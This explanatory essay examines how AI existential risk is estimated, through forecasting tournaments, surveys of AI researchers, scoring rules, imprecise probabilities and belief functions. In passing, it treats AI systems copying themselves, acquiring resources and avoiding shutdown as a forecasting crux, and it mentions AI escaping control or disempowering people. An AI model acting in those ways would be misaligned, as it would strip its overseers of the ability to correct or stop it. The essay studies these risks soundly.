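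The two groups had similar expectations of AI's capabilities, despite their different estimates of the risk. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow, and how fast. The median answer for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

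The two groups were also close on a broader question. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a severe fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. Karger infers that the sceptics are worried too, but about a later danger. This is only partly right, because the question covered more outcomes as well as a longer period. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 points would fall before 2100, far more than the 0.12% they gave to an existential catastrophe by then. So they must think that most of the danger comes later, or that most of it is from disasters less severe than an existential catastrophe.

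The researchers also found that the two groups differed in ways that had little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

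Commenters disagreed about how to judge this last difference. One thought the concerned group had no choice, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is no alternative to making them, and that the group's failure to persuade forecasters with excellent records is a strong sign that its argument is not good enough. The strength of that evidence depends on how often such forecasters accept arguments for unprecedented change that later prove correct. If they rarely do, they would probably have rejected this one even if it was sound.

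Other adversarial collaborations have shifted people's beliefs more. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports interviews with 29 scholars who had completed 13 such projects between them. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated. But scholars who collaborate on an experiment usually get a result to argue about, while the forecasters in 2023 were arguing about an event that might happen decades later.

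### The value of information

The participants also had to find cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030. The institute compared the cruxes by value of information, which is the average size of the change a forecaster expects the answer to make to their forecast. The measure ignores the direction of the change because, by conservation of expected evidence, the upward and downward changes always average zero.

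Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability to an existential catastrophe by 2100. The table measures changes in this probability by their squares, one of several reasonable choices. The last row describes an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen, because no question could be more informative.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Credence after "yes" | Credence after "no" | Average squared change | Share of the oracle's value |
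|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fairly likely warning sign | 20% | 30% | 5% | 0.0100 | 11% |
| A shocking but very unlikely event | 0.1% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.0006 | 0.7% |
| The oracle | 10% | 100% | 0% | 0.0900 | 100% |

The shocking event would change the forecaster's mind far more if it happened, but they think it very unlikely, so asking about it is worth little. In a Forecasting Research Institute example of a question with no value of information, someone with a p(doom) of 3% sees a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030, but their p(doom) would be 3% whether or not the attack happened.

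One of the best cruxes in the 2023 study was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said such a finding would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Karger points out that, despite the tenfold increase, the question had little value of information for them because they didn't expect the finding. On the squared measure, the question's value to them was less than a thousandth of the value of the oracle's answer.

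Progress in alignment research would have changed the concerned group's estimates most. A war of at least a year between major powers would also have changed them a lot, perhaps because it would speed up investment in AI. The sceptics' estimates depended more on whether lethal technologies appeared or AI was actually shown to seek power. Neither group expected to learn much about the risk of catastrophe from AI's near-term economic effects or from progress in most of its abilities.

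The institute expected one of its top cruxes to close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between the two sides, or roughly 5%. Nobody can expect their own credence to move on average, but each side can expect the other's to move because they give the crux different probabilities. If a concerned participant thought the METR finding had a 40% chance, for example, they would expect the sceptics' 0.1% to average about 0.45% after the question resolved, which is more than four times as high but still far below 20%.

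The researchers had hoped to find better cruxes. They suggest that people who disagree this much probably can't find a single question that would bring them much closer, because if one existed they would already disagree less. One of the more informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could be conformity, but it could also be reasonable, since a colleague may change their mind because of evidence that nobody thought to ask about.

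### Conditional trees

The institute tested a way to find better questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. They asked each person for a probability that AI would cause human extinction (a fall in the world's population below 5,000) by 2100. Then they asked which events with at least a 10% chance of happening would substantially change that probability. They wrote 75 precise questions based on the answers.

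Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would update their forecasts if it happened. The researchers compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative. If the two methods were equally good, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2.5% of the time. Among questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, the new ones were 11 times as informative, but that difference could more easily have been due to chance.

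The most informative question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and a weak response to them, had 6.3% of the oracle's value. Another, worth 3.6%, was whether AI systems would take basic rights away from many people in some country by 2030, for instance by stopping at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election. The most informative popular question, about success in aligning superintelligent AI, was worth 0.28%.

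So "nine times as informative" means nine times a very small amount. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because people usually write questions for forecasting websites about topics that interest them in themselves, not to find clues about extinction. The eight superforecasters made difficult conditional estimates quickly, and all of them were fairly sceptical about AI risk. Experts in the study found questions about alignment more informative than the superforecasters did, so a list chosen by experts would have looked different.

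The measure also depends on forecasters' predictions of how they would change their credence. A person who predicts that a warning sign would double their credence may explain it away when it comes. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking whether forecasters update as they predicted when questions begin to resolve in 2030.

### The forecasts that have resolved

The 2022 tournament included many short-term questions so that the institute could see whether accurate forecasters have different views about extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

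Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The table shows the average probability each group gave in 2022 to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
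| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four outcomes aren't independent, because the same advances in language models contributed to all of them. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, which is too high. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts' view by less than 4 to 1, and the right figure for all four is somewhere in between.

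This is good evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because both groups in the 2023 collaboration said that progress in most AI abilities would hardly change their estimates of catastrophe. By that standard, a superforecaster who was badly wrong about the Olympiad should raise their probability of extinction only slightly, though they might also reconsider whether AI progress and extinction are so loosely connected.

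The experts had no such advantage on other subjects. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

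Both did much better than the public. But the typical participant did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but there is no sign that it beat extending the trend.

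The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others.

This result gives no way to settle the argument by trusting the best forecasters, but the test was weak. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, so a participant could score well on topics such as hydrogen while being wrong about language models. Karger had warned in 2024 that the results might be muddled, because people who disagree about 2100 often make similar forecasts for the next few years. He said that an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line at the start.

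More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor think even a much longer record wouldn't help. They argue that scoring rules barely penalize a forecaster who greatly overestimates rare events, so someone could have an excellent record and still give a 1% chance to a disaster whose true probability is one in a million.

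Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. In both sets, the true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1. F always gives the true probability, and so does G, except that G never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier rule, before F had a 95% chance of a better average score.

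The lowest probability that G will give is ε, here 0.01. A fraction ε of events have a true probability below ε, so the two forecasters give different probabilities on 1% of events. On those events, G's expected penalty is higher than F's by about ε ÷ 4 under the logarithmic rule and ε² ÷ 3 under the Brier rule. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is therefore about ε² ÷ 4, or 0.000025, under the logarithmic rule, and ε³ ÷ 3, or 0.0000003, under the Brier rule.

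Differences this small are hard to distinguish from luck. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single penalty at about 0.1, so the average of N penalties has a standard deviation of √(0.1 ÷ N). That standard deviation must be well below F's advantage for us to be confident that F is better. N therefore has to be on the order of 1 ÷ ε⁴ under the logarithmic rule and 1 ÷ ε⁶ under the Brier rule, which gives the hundred million and the trillion. These rough figures leave out constants. Including them raises the figures to about two billion and two trillion, which makes the argument even stronger on its own assumptions.

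The assumption that F and G predict different events doesn't hold in a tournament, where everybody answers the same questions. We can then compare the two penalties event by event, and wherever F and G gave the same probability, the difference is exactly zero whatever the outcome. This removes most of the luck, so F now needs only about 100,000 forecasts under either rule. Only about 1,000 of these concern events with a true probability below 1%, and the rest contribute nothing, so a tournament of only such rare events would need about 1,000 questions.

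Bigger overestimates are easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were correct, the chance of seeing none would be only 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call systematic overestimates of this kind "simply empirically undetectable".

In practice, though, they are close to right. Nobody has 300 independent questions about unprecedented disasters that will resolve within a few years, and the tournament had only 38 resolved questions on all subjects. Distinguishing 0.01% from one in a million by the same method would take about 30,000 questions. Even a forecaster who proved reliable on thousands of rare events, such as plane crashes and lottery wins, might be unreliable about AI, which has no good reference class.

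Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic rule pushes estimates up. They think its infinite penalty for a wrong forecast of 0 means that a forecaster with only a vague range in mind should report the upper end. This isn't quite right, because the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster reports the mean of the range, weighted by how plausible each value is.

The mean can still be surprisingly high. If a forecaster thinks that 0.001%, 0.1% and 10% are equally plausible values for a risk, the median is 0.1% but the mean is 3.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in a footnote that the median may be closer to what we mean by the person's true belief. But the rules of probability require the mean, for the same reason that a small chance of a flawed argument can dominate a tiny estimate of risk. If the forecaster faced many independent risks like this one, with the three values equally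 common, about 3.4% of them would occur, so the scoring rule isn't inflating the estimate in this case.

### Reciprocal scoring

A forecast for 2100 can't be scored until then, so the tournament used a substitute called reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. Suppose two groups of forecasters can't communicate, and each member is rewarded for coming close to the other group's median. If everyone expects careful work to bring people closer to the truth, the best way to predict the other group's median is to do the same careful work and report the result. Researchers tested the method on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, and the forecasts were as good as those produced by ordinary scoring.

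The reward leads to honest and careful forecasts only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the right answer and they have no easier way of predicting one another. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both assumptions when the subject is extinction from AI. They think there is too little evidence for more effort to help. And because the institute published its results in 2023, anyone in a new tournament can guess that other people will start from the published medians. A forecaster who privately believes 10%, but expects the superforecasters to stay near 0.38%, earns more by answering 0.38%, so estimates could converge over the years without anybody learning anything about AI.

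The published medians can't have affected the 2022 tournament, and its participants didn't cluster around a single answer. The more relevant problem was that participants were poor at predicting each other's views. Karger and colleagues found that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Reciprocal scoring would cost such people money for misjudging other participants, whether or not they were right about AI.

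### Who takes part

A few elections would reveal a selection bias among election forecasters. If results can't correct forecasts of existential risk in the same way, the choice of forecasters matters more. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that several kinds of selection inflate the estimates. People often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. Within AI safety, they say, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. Forecasting as a hobby also overlaps with effective altruism, a movement much concerned with existential risk, so people worried about that risk may be more likely to take up forecasting.

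The tournament's survey of its participants provides some evidence for this. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, which makes the suspicion more plausible for the experts. The experts' higher estimates also fit it, although people who had already concluded that the risk was high would have had good reason to go to such meetings.

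Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the choice of whether to take part could have biased the results in both directions. The most worried experts may have refused to spend 50 hours on a forecasting exercise when they could be working to reduce the risks, which would make the experts' median too low. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger. If others felt the same way, the superforecasters who did take part were more worried than superforecasters in general. About half of the experts also dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and nobody knows what the dropouts would have said.

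Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they find those reasons less persuasive and set them aside because they put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. But anyone trying to find the right credence has to consider errors in both directions.

The resolved questions give only a hint about which errors are larger. If belief in the power of AI had distorted the experts' judgement, we might expect them to have overestimated its progress, but they underestimated it. A person could still underestimate what AI will be able to do while overestimating the chance that it will kill everyone.

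One commenter on the 2023 study pointed instead to motives, arguing that AI safety researchers have a reason to want to be right, since they would be among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster would lose very little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. This difference is real but smaller than the commenter suggests, because superforecasters have reputations for resisting exciting stories and may not want to be seen falling for one.

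### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach more people than tournaments, but respondents spend minutes on a question instead of weeks. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. The question didn't include a date, so neither figure can be compared directly with the tournament's 3% for extinction by 2100.

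Narayanan and Kapoor object that researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey. They also doubt that combining many answers helps here. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, as it did on the tournament's short-term questions, but leaves any error that most respondents share.

Field used his 2025 survey of 111 AI experts to look for the reasons behind estimates of existential risk. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to want general AI sooner than those who saw it as an agent that might escape control.

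About 77% of all the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think that a 1% risk deserves serious work and that colleagues who say 50% are exaggerating.

Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Only 15% of experts familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the other experts. But the relationship between familiarity and scepticism is often weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

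The direction of cause is also unclear. Safety researchers know these terms because of their jobs, which they probably chose partly because they were worried. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts, so a sceptic could say that they worry because they know too little about how AI works.

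Field's survey included an experiment that could have distinguished between these explanations. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages. Three were warnings about the dangers of advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. If unfamiliarity with the arguments caused the scepticism, reading them should have reduced it. Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, and five minutes of reading gives little familiarity with a subject, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

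## Ranges and other measures in place of one number

Forecasting tournaments ask each person for a single number. Someone who has studied AI for years and someone who has never thought about it can both answer 10%, and their answers don't show who knows more. Some critics would therefore replace the number with a range, or with several numbers that also express how much the person knows.

### Weight of evidence

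The economist John Maynard Keynes described the distinction behind this complaint in 1921. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it always adds to the total amount of evidence, which Keynes called the weight of the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) contrasts weight with balance, which is how far the evidence favours one side. A coin that has landed heads in half of 100 tosses and an untossed coin of unknown bias both have a 50% probability of heads, but the evidence has weight only for the first coin.

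Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that a probability doesn't have to express how much evidence is behind it, because anyone who wants to know can ask. Bayesians can also point out that the amount of evidence behind a probability affects how easily it moves. By Laplace's rule, if the next toss is heads, the probability of heads rises from 50% to 50.5% for the coin tossed 100 times, and from 50% to 67% for the untossed coin.

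Two people who give the same probability of AI catastrophe can respond differently to the same evidence. Suppose Anna and Ben both give existential catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 10%, and both give a 50% probability to the theory that training produces goals nobody intended. Anna has studied how companies and governments respond to accidents, and thinks the risk is 11% if the theory is true and 9% if it is false. Ben knows little about such responses, and thinks the risk is 19% if the theory is true and 1% if it is false. They then learn of an experimental result that had an 80% chance of occurring if the theory is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Both become 80% sure of the theory. Anna's probability of catastrophe rises to 0.8 × 11% + 0.2 × 9%, or 10.6%, and Ben's rises to 0.8 × 19% + 0.2 × 1%, or 15.4%.

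Other evidence can still move Anna's number, and news about governments might move it more than Ben's. Since both start at 10%, the total variance of their future changes until the answer is known must be the same, but they differ in which evidence will move them and when. A number may also stay still because the person who holds it is stubborn.

Stability also can't justify the choices many people make in an experiment devised by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. These people would rather bet on red than on blue, but they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense only if red is more probable than blue, and the second only if blue is more probable than red, so no single set of probabilities fits both. Defenders of ranges think it is reasonable to prefer known chances. The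 economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest instead that people are applying a habit from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet may have rigged it.

### Sets of probabilities

An imprecise credence is a set of probabilities held instead of a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee whose members each have precise credences. The person with the imprecise credence believes whatever all the members agree on, and when evidence arrives, each member updates separately by conditionalising on it.

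The table shows three committee members whose probabilities of catastrophe run from 1% to 40%, the range Carlsmith found when he varied his premises. The members agree on how strong the evidence is.

| Before | After evidence with a ratio of 5 | After evidence with a ratio of 0.2 instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 35.7% | 2.2% |
| 40% | 76.9% | 11.8% |

The alarming evidence widens the range from 39 percentage points to 72, and the reassuring evidence narrows it from 39 to about 12. In both cases the highest member's odds are still 66 times the lowest member's.

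One reason to prefer a set of probabilities is that ignorance doesn't determine a single number. Suppose someone knows only that AI will take between 1 and 100 years to go from matching humans to far surpassing them. If they treat every duration as equally likely, the chance that it takes less than ten years is 9%. But they could describe the same ignorance as a speed between 1% and 100% of the distance per year, and if they treat every speed as equally likely, the chance is 91%. A set can include both answers. Benétreau-Dupin (2018), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, adds that spreading probability evenly isn't neutral, because it commits a person to thinking that a quantity is three times as likely to fall in one interval as in another a third as long.

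### Belief inertia

Someone who claims to know nothing might include every probability from 0 to 1 in their set, but then they can't learn anything from ordinary evidence. Evidence 1,000 times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not would raise a probability of 10% to 99%, 0.1% to 50%, and one in a million to 0.1%. For any posterior, some probability in the original set would be updated to it, so the set still runs from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Excluding 0 and 1, as Cromwell's rule requires, doesn't help, because the set of all probabilities strictly between them doesn't shrink either.

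A person can avoid getting stuck by leaving out the extremes. If their set runs from 1% to 99%, evidence with a combined ratio of 10,000 brings every member to at least 99%. But if it starts at 0.1%, the same evidence brings the lowest member only to 91%, and if it starts at one in a million, only to 1%. The choice of where the set begins is therefore as arbitrary as the single number the set was meant to replace. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the dilemma this creates for people who want their beliefs to reflect only their evidence. They either get stuck or seem to need something besides evidence before their beliefs can change. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that the problem is widespread for people whose sets include every credence compatible with their evidence.

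Peter Walley, a statistician who developed much of the theory, was not persuaded by this objection. He considered complete ignorance a trivial state from which nobody should expect useful conclusions, and noted that sets of probabilities close to it can still give reasonable ones. The philosopher Seamus Bradley argues that, despite inertia, some imprecise credences are better than precise ones at allowing learning and avoiding arbitrary dependence on how a problem is presented.

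A range can also widen no matter which result a person sees. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, someone writes a claim you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, with the true one on the heads side. They paint over the heads and tails markings, toss the coin, and show you that the claim landed face up. The coin therefore landed heads if and only if the claim is true. Your probability of heads was exactly 50%, but now it has to match your probability for the claim, which runs from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the negation had landed face up. Each committee member obeys conservation of expected evidence, yet you could foresee that looking at the coin would leave you with no definite opinion about whether it landed heads.

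### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person never has an imprecise credence. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. A precise probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems silly, and a range such as 10% to 80% is tempting.

Suppose someone offers you two bets, one right after the other, and tells you about both in advance. With Bet A, you lose $10 if the next object is toothpaste and win $15 if it isn't. With Bet B, you win $15 if it is toothpaste and lose $10 if it isn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. A person with a single probability for toothpaste will accept A if it is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so they always accept at least one. But someone whose range is 10% to 80% has committee members for and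 against each bet. If that person may choose freely when the members disagree, they could refuse both bets and miss the guaranteed $5.

They could instead bet according to the middle of the range, 45%, and pay up to $45 for a ticket worth $100 if toothpaste comes next. Elga objects that evidence too vague to justify a precise probability is also too vague to justify a precise price. They could also adopt a rule that anyone who has refused A must accept B. Elga replies that refusing A changes neither B's payoffs nor their beliefs about the bag, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to let that refusal affect whether they accept B.

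Elga later conceded, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), that his argument does not work against one rule. A person following this rule rates each option by the lowest expected result any committee member gives it, then picks the option with the highest rating. They see that if they accept A, they will then accept B to lock in the $5, and that if they refuse A, they will refuse B too and gain nothing. So they accept both.

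Strangely, the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid information. Suppose someone can win $15 if White's coin landed heads and lose $10 if it landed tails. Before looking at the coin, they give heads a probability of 50%, so the bet is worth $2.50 to them. After looking, the most pessimistic probability in their set makes tails certain, so they refuse the bet. They would therefore pay up to $2.50 not to look.

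Other philosophers reject Elga's demand. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that his assumptions are too strong and that a person with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also denies that Elga has established his conclusion. The best reply to Elga is that the fault he found in some decision rules doesn't show that the evidence about the bag supports one number. But it remains hard to make decisions with a range. A 2026 forum post with the same title as Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, used the paper to dismiss the argument that an impartial altruist is never justified in preferring one action to another, because that argument depends on imprecise credences.

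Suppose a government can spend $5 billion to prevent a disaster that would otherwise cost it $100 billion, and it puts the probability of that disaster at 1% to 40%. The expected cost of doing nothing is then between $1 billion and $40 billion. The government should spend the money if it goes by the highest probability in the range, but not if it goes by the lowest. If it acts only when every probability in the range favors the same choice, it has no answer. Benétreau-Dupin lists five such rules, and nothing in the range determines which to use. A government can avoid the problem only where it has an option that does well across the whole range.

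### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes another way to show how much a person doesn't know. He argues that probability works well for randomness, but that our uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6. At least two sides have no star, so the probability is at most 4/6. Since one of the three sides you have seen has a star, you might estimate it as 1/3. Lohn calls the lower bound Belief and the upper bound Plausibility. Both come from a theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

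In this theory, evidence for a claim can be weak without being evidence against it. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard, the jury has a Belief of 80% that he is guilty. The other 20% isn't evidence that he is innocent, because if the witness is unreliable, the accusation tells the jury nothing.

Lohn asks each expert for three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N. He calculates the probability as C ÷ (C + N), which leaves out the ignorance.

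| [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | C ÷ (C + N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% |

An expert with the second triplet knows everything relevant and thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely, while an expert with the third knows almost nothing and can barely rule it out. Both would say 25%, and Lohn reasonably thinks a policymaker should know which of these positions the number represents. He also shows that the 0.1% and 25% groups in the 2023 forecasting study could in principle have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and differ only in how strong they consider the case against it and how much they don't know. He acknowledges that nobody asked the groups the questions needed to find out, and that their stated reasons suggest different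 Beliefs.

The last column depends on the strong assumption that the unknown part would divide in the same proportion as the known part. In the third triplet, the 25% is calculated from only 0.4% of the total. If the expert split the unknown part evenly instead, they would get 49.9%. In the last triplet, the formula gives a 100% probability of catastrophe from modest evidence for it and none against it. A Bayesian would handle the unknown part with a prior, but would then have to choose that prior, a choice Lohn's method seemed to avoid.

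### Combining experts

Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. Suppose first that they have no ignorance, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. The rules multiply the experts' numbers, which gives a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 to agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 to agreement on no catastrophe. The remaining 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29 is conflict.

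Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other two weights by 0.71 so that they add up to 1. Ronald Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Lohn recommends a kind of averaging called logarithmic pooling if both experts have read the same articles. The table also shows the result if the experts assign only their 15% and 20%, and the remaining 85% and 80% count as ignorance.

| Treatment of the two experts | Belief | Plausibility |
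|---|---|---|
| No ignorance, Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| No ignorance, Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| No ignorance, logarithmic pooling | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| The rest is ignorance, either Dempster's or Yager's rule | 32% | 100% |

Dempster's rule combines the two experts' estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if both experts started from a prior of 50% and each found independent evidence against catastrophe. If they had started from 10%, their estimates would reflect independent evidence for catastrophe, and Bayes' theorem would give 28%. An analyst who uses Dempster's rule here is therefore implicitly assuming a prior of 50%, even without mentioning one.

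Dempster's rule can also give absurd results when experts disagree sharply. Lohn cites a 1986 paper on this by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Suppose one expert gives 99% to a safe future and 1% to permanent disempowerment, while another gives 99% to extinction and 1% to permanent disempowerment. The only outcome both allow is disempowerment, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.01. The rule discards everything else, so it assigns 100% to an outcome that both experts thought very unlikely. Most of the problem comes from each expert giving 0% to the outcome the other thought most likely. If each moved 0.1 percentage points from their own most likely outcome to the one they had ruled out, disempowerment would fall to about 5%.

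Lohn calls the variety of strange answers "an important shortcoming". He also accepts that people's Beliefs are as hard to check as their probabilities, and may be less accurate because analysts have had less practice with them. His main aim is clearer communication. He wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. Those questions are useful even to someone who never combines the answers.

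A policymaker still can't act on Belief and Plausibility alone. Lohn notes that when we know very little, Plausibility may be alarmingly high and so motivate more aggressive policies. But any catastrophe that nobody can rule out has a Plausibility near 100%, including many that don't deserve a response. For a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a precaution, a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7% are no more useful than a very wide range.

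### Confidence in an estimate

American intelligence officials faced this problem in 2011, when they tried to judge whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%. President Obama found the discussion confusing and settled on 50–50. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman told KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) that this gave the most weight to the lowest and least credible estimates. A weighted average of 40% and 95%, for example, is 50% only if the 40% gets a weight of 82%.

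*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) argues that a range always implies a single estimate, so analysts should give that estimate and report their confidence in it separately. Defenders of imprecise credences would object that a range implies a single estimate only if someone can say how plausible each value in it is, and that nobody can do this for AI risk. Even without a single estimate, though, decision-makers still have to choose, as the president did when deciding whether to order the raid on Bin Laden's compound.

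In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts:

- **Reliability of the evidence:** how far the estimate rests on facts about this case rather than on the analyst's prior.
- **Range of reasonable opinion:** how widely the analyst thinks sensible estimates could vary.
- **Responsiveness:** how much new information might change the estimate.

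These three parts of confidence can vary separately. Climate scientists may have detailed evidence and still disagree widely because they use different models, while someone with a strong prior may see only one reasonable answer despite having hardly any evidence. In an experiment by Friedman and Zeckhauser, each part affected how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions. In a second experiment, inexperienced forecasters could consistently tell the three apart.

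The reliability of a probability estimate doesn't change the expected value calculated from it, but it can affect whether an action is justified. In 2007 Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, told President Bush that a reactor in Syria was certainly part of a weapons programme, but that he had low confidence in this judgment because his analysts couldn't find the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to strike. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that governments shouldn't restrict people on the basis of unreliable estimates of AI risk.

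People may also misjudge how confident they should be. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, though two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

Responsiveness helps people decide whether to act now or wait. Suppose Anna and Ben haven't yet seen the result of their experiment, and each can pay $12 billion for a precaution that would prevent a $100 billion loss from an AI catastrophe. Both put the probability of catastrophe at 10%, which makes the expected loss $10 billion, so neither would buy the precaution today. Anna would still refuse if the result raised her probability to 10.6%, so she has no reason to wait for it. There is a 50% chance that the result will raise Ben's probability to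 15.4%, where the precaution would be worth $3.4 billion more than it costs. Being able to decide after the experiment is worth half of that to him, or $1.7 billion, provided the catastrophe doesn't come first.

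## From a probability to a decision

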